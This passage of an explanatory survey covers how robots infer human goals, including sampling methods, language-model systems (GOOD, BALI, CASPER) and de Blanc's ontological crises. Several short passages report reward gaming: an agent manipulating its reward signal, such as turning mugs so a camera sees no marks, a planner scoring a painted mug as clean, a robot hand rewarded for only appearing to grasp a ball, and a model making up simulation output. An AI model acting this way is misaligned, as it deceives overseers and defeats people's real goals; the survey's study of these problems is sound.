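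In four other scenarios, the first few moves suggested the wrong word. In one, people still favoured "atom" and "custom" at the eighth step because of the misleading start, and so did SIPS with two samples. The proposer on its own no longer favoured them, since it doesn't store its earlier guesses. With more samples, SIPS mostly avoided such mistakes because it kept proposing new words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people don't look for new explanations after every action. A robot meant to predict people's guesses might copy this habit, but a robot meant to help people probably shouldn't.

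### Accuracy and cost

The next table shows the time each method took per action on a laptop, and the average probability it gave the true word.

| Method | Seconds per action | Probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 samples | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 samples | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Proposals alone, 50 samples | 0.003 | 0.146 |

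The probabilities are low partly because many words are still possible early in a scenario. A more thorough search for the agent's plans raised them to 0.186 for exact inference and 0.204 for SIPS with 20 samples, but it also raised the time per action to 38 and 2.1 seconds, respectively.

The approximation may have beaten the exact calculation because the proposer's preference for the latest tower suited these scenarios. Exact inference gives the best results on average only when the goals and actions come from the model's own probabilities, and here the researchers chose the words and designed the moves. Extra samples do not seem to have brought SIPS closer to exact inference, since its score was about the same with 50 samples as with two instead of moving towards 0.153.

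More samples made the results steadier. With two samples, the probability of the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218 between runs, larger than the average probability. With 50 samples, the standard deviation was 0.049. This matters for a robot because it watches a person once and can't average over 100 runs.

The filter can also make up for a poor proposer. One simpler proposer picked a tower at random. With five samples, it gave the true word a probability of 0.071 on its own and 0.162 with the filter, almost the same as the 0.163 that SIPS achieved with the best proposer and five samples.

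### New words from old letters

Block Words is open-ended in that nobody gives the observer a list of goals. However, every possible goal is an English word spelled with the blocks on the table, so exact inference could check them all, though slowly. Zhi-Xuan's *2024 faculty research statement* (2024) describes the research as scaling to "hundreds of possible goals", which is few compared with the goals a person could have in a kitchen.

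Adding words doesn't extend the ontology, because the letters are fixed. If the agent were stacking the blocks so that their colours alternated, the proposer would still suggest English words, and the algorithm might assign a high probability to one of them.

A kitchen version would need to know which kitchen subgoals go together. A spelling model can learn this from word lists, but no equally simple source exists for what people do with mugs. Some newer systems, including the one in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose possible goals.

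### When the proposer misses the true goal

The filter can evaluate only the goals that the proposer generates. In one scenario, the agent was spelling "chump", but its moves also suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and SIPS with two samples didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference, which had "chump" on its list from the start, gave it a substantial probability two steps earlier.

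Suppose the proposer suggests the true goal once in 1,000 tries. Over 12 steps with two proposals each, the filter has a 2.4% chance of ever considering that goal. With 50 proposals per step, the chance rises to 45%. If the proposer does suggest the goal, the filter can recover at once, because it counts all the earlier actions that fit the goal as evidence. But it also divides the goal's weight by the 0.001 probability of proposing it, which makes the weight huge. The estimates may be right on average over many runs but far too low in most runs and far too high in a few.

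*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this kind of weighting needs roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution the filter estimates and the one it draws from. If the actions leave no doubt about the goal and the proposer suggests that goal once in 1,000 tries, D is the logarithm of 1,000, so the filter needs about 1,000 samples. If the proposer can never suggest the goal, the filter can't find it however many samples it draws.

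Scaling the weights into shares hides the problem, but a robot can detect it from the weights before scaling. Naesseth and colleagues explain that the average of these unscaled weights estimates how probable the observations are under the whole model. The robot could compare this estimate with the probability that someone moving at random would produce the same actions, and doubt its candidate goals if random movement explains the actions better.

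*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses a cruder check on a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot helps with whichever goal looks most likely, but if the person steers away from what it would do for every candidate goal, it gives her full control. When it prompts the language model for more goals, the prompt lists the ones she has rejected.

This system doesn't divide by the proposal probability. Each goal's starting weight is its share of the language model's suggestions that the robot kept. These shares are a reasonable prior if the language model suggests each goal about as often as people want it. If it doesn't, the mismatch biases the robot's beliefs. The robot also tends to drop goals suggested only once, which saves time but can remove the goal the person has, if that goal is rarely suggested, like "chump".

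When none of the candidates fits, the proposer may have missed a goal that the robot can express, or the robot may lack a concept that the goal requires. The weights look equally bad in both cases. The robot can reasonably ask for more proposals first, since that takes no effort from the person. But if the robot has no predicate for dirt, a list of particular mugs may fit today's actions perfectly, and the robot will then stop looking.

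## What do language models add, and do they extend the ontology?

A language model can generate the goal "every dirty mug is in the sink" for a robot that has no predicate for dirt. The model's training text includes many dirty mugs, so nobody has to list the goal in advance. But the goal is only a sentence, and to act on it, the robot has to work out from its camera which mugs are dirty.

Some systems also use language models to judge how well each goal fits what a person has said or done. This replaces the hand-built model of how people act, so the robot's conclusions depend on how good the language model's judgements are.

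### Goals as ordinary sentences

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD, a system that infers a person's goal from conversation. Its candidate goals are ordinary sentences such as "I want cocoa".

To apply Bayes' rule, GOOD needs the likelihood P(u | g), the probability that someone with goal g would make the remark u. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so it can be used to calculate the probability of a remark that someone has made. GOOD prompts the model to role-play a person who wants g, then multiplies the probabilities of the words in the remark. "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable for someone who wants cocoa than for someone who wants noodles.

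The list of goals starts with one entry, the "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model simulates a person with no stated goal. This entry serves the same purpose as "something else" in the laptop example, but its likelihood comes from the language model instead of a number the designer chose. Whenever the Unspecified Goal is the most probable entry, GOOD prompts the model for new goals.

Suppose the person says "I'd like something refreshing" and the list of goals contains only cocoa and noodles. With these invented likelihoods, the remark triggers a search for new goals, and the model generates lemonade as a candidate.

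| Goal | Likelihood of the remark | Probability before the search | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.0001 | 19% | 4% |
| Noodles | 0.00002 | 4% | 1% |
| Unspecified | 0.0004 | 77% | 16% |
| Lemonade | 0.002 | not on the list | 79% |

GOOD then acts on the few most probable goals, or does nothing if the Unspecified Goal is still the most probable. It also drops goals that stay at the bottom of the list for several rounds or that the model classifies as unsuitable.

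Near-duplicate goals can distort the result. If "dirty mugs in the sink" and "used mugs in the sink" get 30% each, the Unspecified Goal can lead with 40%, even though the robot has good evidence about the sink. The published pseudocode also doesn't carry probabilities from one round to the next. Earlier remarks count only because the model reads the transcript, so a reply like "yes, thanks", which suits almost any goal, could make the robot uncertain again.

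Ma and colleagues first tested the likelihoods on their own. They took multiple-choice questions with five answers each, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of every answer, and used the 20 paraphrases as goals. The remark was the correct answer in its original wording. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 ranked a paraphrase of that answer first 94.4% of the time, and a version almost nine times larger did so 88.3% of the time. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these figures by only one or two points. But recognising a paraphrase is easier than inferring a goal from a vague remark.

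The full GOOD system handled ten shopping tasks and five household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o-mini playing the person. It did significantly better than a version that asked a language model directly which goal on the list was most likely, but had little advantage over a version that kept no goals and chose actions straight from the transcript. A language model rated GOOD higher than this second version on the shopping tasks, but human raters found no significant difference in either setting. The explicit goals let the robot measure its uncertainty, but these tests don't show that people got better help as a result.

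### Speech and actions in the kitchen

Ghose and colleagues use the cook's actions as well as speech. The robot that hears "I want a quick Italian dinner" uses their method, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). After each action, a language model condenses what the cook has said and done into one sentence, lists the dishes that fit, and scores how well each matches. A dish can drop off the list when the cook fetches something that doesn't belong in it, and the model can add a new one at any step. The robot uses these scores as its probabilities, without calculating a prior and a likelihood for each dish.

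The robot and the cook take turns, so the robot has to do something useful before it knows the dish. BALI uses *attractor scores*, which measure how strongly each candidate dish and each stated preference calls for an action. The total for action a is

S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

where F_g(a) is the score of the action for dish g, F_l(a) is its score for preference l, and the weights w determine how much each counts. Another language model supplies the scores. Suppose the cook wants something healthy, the candidates are fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, and every weight is 1.

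| Action | Oatmeal | Parfait | "Healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch fruit | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Boil water | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Fetch chocolate chips | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The robot fetches fruit, which is useful for both dishes. In practice, it adds up the totals over short sequences of actions by both partners, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after the cook's next move.

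BALI can also ask a question. It measures the robot's uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is 0 when the robot is certain and log n when n dishes are equally likely. The robot asks when

H > C(t) × log n

where C(t) is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.4 over six steps, and the robot gives three dishes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. H is then 0.64. Three steps after its last question, the threshold is 0.77 and the robot stays quiet. After five steps, the threshold is 0.55 and it asks.

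Ghose and colleagues included log n because identifying the right candidate is worth more when there are more candidates. But multiplying the cost by log n cancels the effect of a longer list, so the rule treats two equally likely dishes the same as 20 equally likely dishes. If a robot gives nearly all its probability to one wrong dish, the entropy is low and the robot won't ask.

To choose a question, BALI estimates how much the possible answers would reduce the entropy. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if oatmeal and a parfait are both plausible. For simplicity, BALI treats all answers as equally likely. This can underestimate a question's usefulness. If a warm dish has 80% probability and the other two dishes are chilled, BALI calculates an expected reduction of 0.29 instead of 0.50.

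Ghose and colleagues simulated 967 cooking sessions. In each, a cook stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and then made one of 30 recipes. The robot either received the list of recipes or did not. The table shows how often the robot's top guess was right and how many unnecessary steps the pair took.

| Method | No list: correct | No list: extra steps | 30 listed recipes: correct | 30 listed recipes: extra steps |
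|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 13.1 | 53.5% | 6.2 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 | 49.1% | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 | 62.5% | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 | 64.0% | 1.6 |

Without questions or a list, BALI's top guess was hardly better than GOOD's, but BALI wasted far fewer steps. GOOD was at a disadvantage because it used only the dialogue and didn't plan ahead. Asking two questions per session raised BALI's accuracy by about 18 percentage points. With a larger language model, accuracy reached 78.9%.

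BALI with questions guessed the dish correctly more often without the list than with it. The two figures may not be comparable, since a guess in free text can match a recipe more loosely than a choice from a list. As expected, the robot took fewer extra steps when it had the list. When it also had many worked examples of how to make each recipe and could ask questions, it took no extra steps and was right 95.0% of the time.

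Even without the list, the simulated cook only made those 30 recipes. Both partners could use only nine kinds of action, such as gathering, pouring and blending, which the designers had defined in PDDL. BALI could name an unlisted dish, but it couldn't add a new way of preparing one. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot arm, in which people announced their actions aloud and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step. It blended a smoothie too early in one trial and poured unwanted oil on a salad in another.

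### Sharing control of a robot arm

The joystick-controlled arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot share control. The language model proposes goals that each pair an action with an object, such as Open(Oven). Once the oven is open, the proposed goals may include putting food in it.

To decide when it has enough proposals, the robot groups those with the same action and object, then calculates

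C = 1 − f/n

C = 1 − f/n, where n is the number of proposals and f is the number of goals proposed exactly once. C is the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next proposal will repeat a goal already on the list. Many one-off goals suggest that the model has others still to propose. The robot stops when C reaches 0.95, as it does with 40 proposals and two one-off goals (1 − 2/40 = 0.95).

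C can reach 1 even if the model never suggests the person's goal. As written, the rule would also stop after two proposals if they agreed, because f would be 0.

The robot then compares the joystick's direction with the direction in which it would move for each goal:

P(joystick | goal) ∝ exp[β (similarity + 1)]

The similarity is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose Open(Oven) and PickUp(Sponge) each start at 0.5, β is 1, and the person steers straight towards the oven, at right angles to the sponge. Open(Oven) rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two. The robot starts to help when a goal passes 0.8, but its movement makes up only a tenth of the combined command, so the person can easily overrule it.

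The robot hands back full control only if the similarity is below 0 for every goal, meaning that the person is steering more than 90 degrees away from all of them. It would therefore not hand back full control to someone heading for an unlisted goal at 80 degrees to the oven.

The robot carries out each goal with a *skill*, a short program written by the language model. If it has no skill for rinsing a mug, the person steers the arm through the task. The robot reduces the arm's path to a few points, and the language model uses them to write a skill for next time. If she later corrects the robot's movements, the model rewrites the skill using her correction.

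Twelve people tried this system in three tabletop scenes, along with plain steering, CASPER, and SAPS, a baseline that used a pretrained control policy and was told the goal aloud. The new system and CASPER started with a library of skills for the first two scenes but none for the third. In the third scene, the new system reached 100% success by the third run, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Eleven participants preferred the new system, and one preferred plain steering.

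People repeated the third scene three times only with the new system, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Plain steering had similar success rates and total times to the new system, whose main benefit was that people spent less time working the joystick. The researchers put printed markers on the objects to keep recognition errors out of the study. A video shows the system working without markers, but the study doesn't measure how well it recognises objects.

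CASPER (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) guesses the person's goal and takes over completely once the person confirms the guess. A vision-language model lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object from the camera images. Several parallel calls then each pick the most likely pair, and CASPER offers to take over only if enough of them agree. This lets it use common sense about the scene. If someone moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, CASPER can guess the pot even when the laptop is closer.

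In a study by Liu and colleagues, 13 people completed 88.9% of tasks with CASPER and 76.4% with plain steering. They were also faster with CASPER. Participants in a later study complained that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses. This suggests that agreement between several calls to the language model is a limited guide to whether a guess is right, since the calls can all make the same mistake. The later study doesn't overturn the original result, because it used a different robot, different tasks and a different language model.

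CASPER has eight skills and cannot learn more. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't represent more detailed wishes, such as a particular path or style of movement. "Keep the mug away from the laptop" is one example. Both joystick systems could handle Place(Mug) for each mug in turn, but their goals can't express "every dirty mug". The language model can write that phrase, but the rest of the system can't use it.

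### How reliable are the model's probabilities?

Language models can also estimate how likely a person's actions are under each goal. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model estimates the probability of an action in a separate call for each hypothesis, and an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has the model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then judge how well the predictions match what the person did. This avoids computing a best plan for every goal, the step that made exact inference so slow in Block Words.

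In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules, for example by giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

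A robot that asks a language model to state a probability in a separate call for each goal could have the same problem. GOOD avoids part of it by reading the model's word probabilities directly. For any one goal, these automatically form a consistent distribution over possible remarks, but they may still poorly predict what a real person would say.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well the models update their beliefs. One test was a game of 20 questions about animals. In the other, the models had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, given all the necessary probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was over 30 percentage points lower than under an exact Bayesian method. With reasoning, they solved the simpler protein problems almost exactly. On harder ones that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes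 made up the simulation's output, but it matched the exact method once it could run code.

Either a program outside the model or a model that can reason and run code can therefore fix the arithmetic. The likelihoods are harder to check. The protein problems included the likelihoods, and in the animal game Filbry and colleagues took them from the model's judgements. Neither test shows whether a model can accurately estimate how likely a particular person is to carry two mugs to the sink and leave a third.

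GOOD's main experiments have a similar limitation, because language models played both the robot's interviewer and the person. A model's remarks may be easier for another model to predict than those of someone who is tired or changes the subject. For BALI, a language model wrote the simulated cook's preferences, and the cook always followed a correct recipe.

Experience with the task can help more than general knowledge. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied vague requests such as "Could you pass that from the sofa?" from someone who has been putting books in a box. Small models trained on the benchmark first inferred the person's subgoal as a predicate, such as "every book is in the box", and then inferred what she wanted passed. They succeeded 64.5% of the time on average and beat GPT-4, which was given detailed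 prompts. GPT-4 is now old, and the small models had the advantage of learning how the benchmark generates its requests. A household robot could gain a similar advantage from watching the same person for months, if it can learn from what it sees.

### From words to mugs

The robot still has to connect the language model's words to what it can perceive and do. GOOD's household tests did not test recognition, because the system received the simulator's contents as text. The designers had also already given it actions to make objects dirty or clean.

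Robots outside a simulator often use *open-vocabulary detectors*, which take a word or phrase and look for matching objects in an image. CASPER uses one called GroundingDINO. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) tested such detectors on 100 image datasets with concepts that rarely appear in the detectors' training data, including some medical conditions and materials. It used *mean average precision*, which measures how well a detector finds and labels objects on a scale from 0 to 100. GroundingDINO scored 49.2 on an older benchmark but only 16 on this one, and less than 2 on difficult medical images.

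Newer detectors may do better. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports a score of 41.8 on rare categories in another benchmark, LVIS, without training on it. The images and scoring differ, so the two results don't measure progress on the same concepts.

*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) notes that these detectors tend to focus on individual nouns and neglect words for relations. A detector asked for "the mug next to the laptop" might return every mug, or the laptop. The robot could then pick the wrong object even though it has the words for what the person wants.

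### Extension or retrieval?

Suppose a robot's planner has no predicate for dirt. A language model generates the label "dirty", a vision-language model classifies each mug as dirty or not, and a program adds the predicate to the planner. For the planner, this fits the definition of ontology extension, because its old predicates could not be used to define dirt.

The argument against this is that the two models were part of the robot from the start. They could already distinguish "dirty" from "clean", and they did not change when the planner gained its predicate. The robot retrieved a concept from a very large store, much as the observer in Block Words retrieves an English word. Adding "dirty" expanded what the planner could express, but the robot as a whole learned nothing new about dirt.

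Even if words can describe anything a person wants, a robot with a language model may still need to extend its ontology, because a description is useful only if the robot can apply it. Suppose a person sets aside the mugs that her brother made, which she recognises by their shape. "Mugs that her brother made" describes them exactly, but the robot can't tell from its camera images who made the mug in her hand, so watching her gives it no evidence for or against that goal.

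It therefore makes sense to count a concept as part of the robot's ontology only if some part of the robot can apply it. By that standard, a language model can extend a planner's ontology by supplying it with grounded predicates. But if the language model counts as part of the robot, the robot is retrieving a concept it already had. The robot as a whole extends its ontology only if it gains a distinction that none of its parts could make before, regardless of how someone words the request.

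### Observations that would separate the two

The brother's mugs would make a good test. A researcher could first give the robot the mugs' name, then many descriptions of their shape, and finally a few labelled examples. After each stage, the robot would sort mugs it had never seen. If a description works and the examples add little, the robot has retrieved or combined concepts it already had. If no description works but the examples do, it has probably learned a new concept.

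The researcher would also need to rule out memorisation. If the robot learned the concept while carrying mugs to the sink, it should be able to use that concept for another goal, such as keeping the brother's mugs on the top shelf. If the robot sorts the mugs just as well after the researcher erases the examples and anything learned from them, the ability didn't come from the examples.

Even if retraining succeeds, the network may already have distinguished the shapes internally and lacked only a label for the difference. To check this, the researcher could leave the original network unchanged and train a very simple classifier on its outputs. If the classifier does as well as the fully retrained network, the robot mainly learned which of its existing distinctions the person cares about.

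Robicheaux and colleagues came close to comparing descriptions with examples. Written instructions with example images helped one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably worse. Retraining on about ten examples of each class worked better than putting examples in the prompt, and a retrained GroundingDINO did best. This suggests that the unchanged models were mostly retrieving concepts they already had, and that new ones required changes to the network. But these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiment didn't check whether the networks already made the necessary distinctions internally.

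None of GOOD, BALI and CASPER learned a concept from a person that its language model couldn't already name. The joystick system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* came closest, because it learned skills for the third scene from the way people steered the arm. Those skills gave the robot new ways to act but no new ways to tell objects apart, and markers had already identified each object.

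## What happens to an inferred goal when the ontology changes?

A robot can gain a concept after it has inferred a goal. Suppose the kitchen robot has watched a person put 20 dirty mugs in the sink and leave the clean ones on the counter, and has inferred the goal "every dirty mug is in the sink". An update then replaces its predicate "dirty" with "stained" and "unsanitary". The robot detects stains with its camera, and works out whether a mug is unsanitary from what has been in it and how it was washed. All 20 mugs in the sink were both stained and unsanitary, and the others were neither. The robot now has to restate the goal, and can do so in at least four ways.

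| Mug | "Stained mugs in the sink" | "Unsanitary mugs in the sink" | "Mugs that are either" | "Mugs that are both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained and unsanitary | Sink | Sink | Sink | Sink |
| Neither | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Stained only | Sink | Leave | Sink | Leave |
| Unsanitary only | Leave | Sink | Sink | Leave |

The robot has seen only mugs from the top two rows, where all four goals agree, so its choice between them depends only on its prior, as it did with mugs A and B.

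The robot can learn a lot from one new mug. If the person leaves a stained but sanitary mug on the counter, two of the four goals become much less likely. The robot learns less from an unstained mug that held raw egg, because if she leaves it on the counter, she may not care about hygiene, or she may not know about the egg.

Keeping the old classifier for "dirty" wouldn't settle the question. It works from pictures, so it would probably classify things by their stains, whatever the person had in mind.

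Adding a feature causes less trouble than splitting, merging or removing a term that the goal uses. In FERL, a new feature starts with a weight of 0, so the old reward keeps its meaning. But if an update merges "mug" and "cup" into "drinking vessel", the robot can no longer express the goal "mugs on the top shelf, cups on the bottom one".

### De Blanc's map between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to an ontology based on quantum physics, the new ontology may have no term for atoms, in which case the agent's goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

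His method translates the goal by comparing how the old and new models of the world behave. Both are *finite state models*, in which the agent takes an action, the model moves to one of a fixed number of hidden states, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The two models can have different states, but they must have the same actions and sensor readings.

In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A *transition matrix* describes each action. This is the one for moving right:

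```
           from 1  from 2  from 3  from 4
to 1          0       0       0       0
to 2          1       0       0       0
to 3          0       1       0       0
to 4          0       0       1       1
```

Each column gives the probabilities of the next cell. Each column of an *output matrix* gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in one cell. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so cell 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

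To translate the goal, the agent needs a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(j) = Σ φ(i, j) × U₀(i)

where j is the new state and the sum runs over the old states i. A second map, written φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse.

The agent chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other. To predict an action in the new corridor, it can translate its current cell into the old corridor, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as the new transition matrix. The sensor readings should also match after translation. The agent therefore looks for the maps that minimise

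Σ KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ KL(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where T₀ and T₁ are the old and new transition matrices, A₀ and A₁ are the output matrices, and the sums run over the actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns, and it is 0 when two matrices agree exactly. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version above follows his explanation in words.

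De Blanc searched for the maps by *hill climbing*, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, so he ran it ten times. The table shows the best φ and the utilities that follow from it.

| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
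| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent should go to the right end, as expected. If it had wanted to stand in old cell 2, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and it would go to new cell 2.

The fit is imperfect because four old cells can't fully represent five new ones. For example, moving right from the new middle cell takes the agent to new cell 4. In translation, the agent starts in old cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to old cell 3 or 4. Translated back, it has only a 0.36 chance of being in new cell 4, which adds 1.02 to the total, using natural logarithms. De Blanc observes that translating a state there and back nearly recovers it, but the middle cell is recovered only 28% of the time.

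De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also leaves open how to handle changes in the sensors, models with different time steps, and continuous states.

### A perfect map to the wrong goal

In the four-cell corridor, the right end is three steps from the left end. In the five-cell corridor, the cell three steps from the left end is new cell 4, one step from the right end. De Blanc's method chooses the right end because the agent can sense it. But suppose the person chose the original cell because the only socket that fits the robot's cable is three steps from the left end. She would then want the robot in new cell 4, which has a utility of 0. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the right end as a less plausible answer, but which answer is better depends on why she chose the cell.

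The same problem can occur when the map between the old and new models fits perfectly, as in an example with a mug. In the robot's old model, a mug is either clean or dirty. Washing makes it clean, making coffee in it makes it dirty, and the camera detects a mark only if it is dirty. The new model has three states: clean, stained only, and unsanitary only. Washing makes any mug clean. Making coffee leaves any mug stained but sanitary, because the boiling water kills the bacteria. The camera detects a mark only on a stained mug.

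| New state | Camera | Matching old state | Translated utility | What she wants if she cares about hygiene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No mark | Clean | 0 | 0 |
| Stained only | Mark | Dirty | −1 | 0 |
| Unsanitary only | No mark | Clean | 0 | −1 |

With this map, every term in de Blanc's formula is exactly 0, and any other φ would get the camera readings wrong. The robot will wash harmless stains and leave mugs that held raw egg, even if its designers specify that a certain mug starts out unsanitary. The translation is right if she cares about stains, but the map would be the same whatever she cares about, because it depends only on the two models' transitions and sensor readings.

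A perfect fit is possible here because the robot can't sense the difference between a clean mug and an unsanitary one. A bacteria sensor would detect the difference, but the method requires both models to have the same sensor readings, and with the new sensor they no longer would.

Another option is to define the goal entirely by sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the ontology changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. He rejects the idea because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal instead. A robot whose goal is a camera picture with no marks in it could turn the mugs round. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies rewards that the agent can't observe directly. It cites de Blanc but avoids translating a reward from one ontology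 to another.

### Replaying past behaviour

The robot could also handle the change by applying inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to its own past actions. It would look for the goal, stated in the new concepts, that best explains them.

Suppose the robot used to tidy the kitchen with its old concept of "dirty". All but five of the mugs it handled were either both stained and unsanitary or neither. Of those five, it put the two that were only stained in the sink and left the three that were only unsanitary on the counter. If a robot does what its goal requires with each mug 90% of the time, these five choices favour "stained" over "unsanitary" by 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1.

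This is less decisive than it looks, because at the time the robot could only go by stains. A robot trying to keep the kitchen hygienic would have done the same under that limit. Once the calculation allows for this, the two goals explain the five mugs equally well, and the odds return to what they were before.

The method therefore gives a sensible answer only if its model of behaviour describes the old ontology and how that ontology related to the goal. That was the problem IRL was supposed to solve. A robot studying itself can at least keep a copy of its old program, but it has no such copy of a person's concepts.

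### Whose concepts should define the goal?

Inferring a person's goal involves two ontologies from the start, the person's and the robot's. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have debated which of the two should define the goal.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and inverse planning interpret a person's actions using the robot's ontology, so they can misread her goals. If she regularly uses cold water to rinse mugs that held raw egg and then puts them back on the shelf, a robot with a concept of bacteria may infer that she doesn't mind unsanitary mugs. A better model of her mistakes would include that she doesn't think about bacteria, but the robot would then be modelling her ontology.

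Alternatively, the robot can infer her concepts along with a goal stated in them, as it did with construals. It then has to decide how to use that goal:

- It can do what she would do. This is fairly safe, but the robot will rinse the mug in cold water too.
- It can search for a plan that looks good in her ontology. The robot may find a faster way to rinse 30 mugs, but it still won't use what it knows about bacteria.
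- It can translate her goal into its own ontology and plan with its own predictions. The mugs may then end up free of bacteria.

Translation could achieve the most, but it has to be very reliable. A planner looks for the outcome with the highest score, so it tends to find states that the translation scores too high. If the translation treats "no visible stain" as "clean", the planner will rate painting the inside of a mug brown as highly as washing it. The translation also has to cover whatever else the person cares about, including her ability to change her mind about how the robot should tidy.

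Some researchers object that this debate starts with the wrong problem. Paul Christiano analyses the *easy goal inference problem*, which is to infer what a person wants given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. This is still hard because people make mistakes, and the data don't separate what they want from what they get wrong. Christiano recommends that researchers pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of doing better than the person one learns from. A good enough model of human mistakes would also have to cover mistakes that come from missing concepts, so it would deal with ontology too. A method for translating ontologies would do little to distinguish people's mistakes from what they want.

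This is a strong objection to using translation as a way to learn human values, but it is weaker when designers write the goal themselves. If they tell a robot to keep mugs free of bacteria and its model of bacteria later changes, the robot has to translate the goal but not infer it.

A map between states may also be unable to capture human concepts at all. Two mugs could be physically identical even though the person's brother made only one of them. A map from each mug's present physical state would treat them alike, unless the state also includes where the mug came from.

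### What a person's feedback can determine

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when feedback determines a goal that depends on the person's own concepts. They describe her ontology as a set of features and assume that the value she gives an outcome is a weighted sum of the features' strengths, as in the reward functions for the mugs. Her feedback has the same form, except that it uses the strengths she *believes* the features have. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball using people's judgements of videos. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding it and rewarded it. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could have inferred that they valued grasping.

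Suppose the person likes two things, removing stains and removing bacteria, but the robot doesn't know how much weight she gives each. She watches the robot wash a mug in hot water, which does both, and gives it a score of 10. The two weights add up to 10, but they could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or anything in between. If she then watches the robot wipe a mug with a damp cloth, knowing that this removes only the stain, and gives it a score of 3, the weights must be 3 for stains and 7 for bacteria.

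Now suppose she wrongly believes that the cloth also removes bacteria, and gives the wipe a score of 10. A robot that assumes her beliefs are accurate will conclude that she cares only about stains. If the robot models her belief correctly, it will recognise that her score only confirms that the two weights add up to 10, and still doesn't determine either weight.

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the robot can do. If it can only wash mugs in hot water, every wash removes both stains and bacteria, so it only needs to know their combined value. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs *complete* when her feedback determines the value of everything that can happen. The model is guaranteed to be complete if every possible combination of features can be produced by scaling and adding the combinations she believes she has seen.

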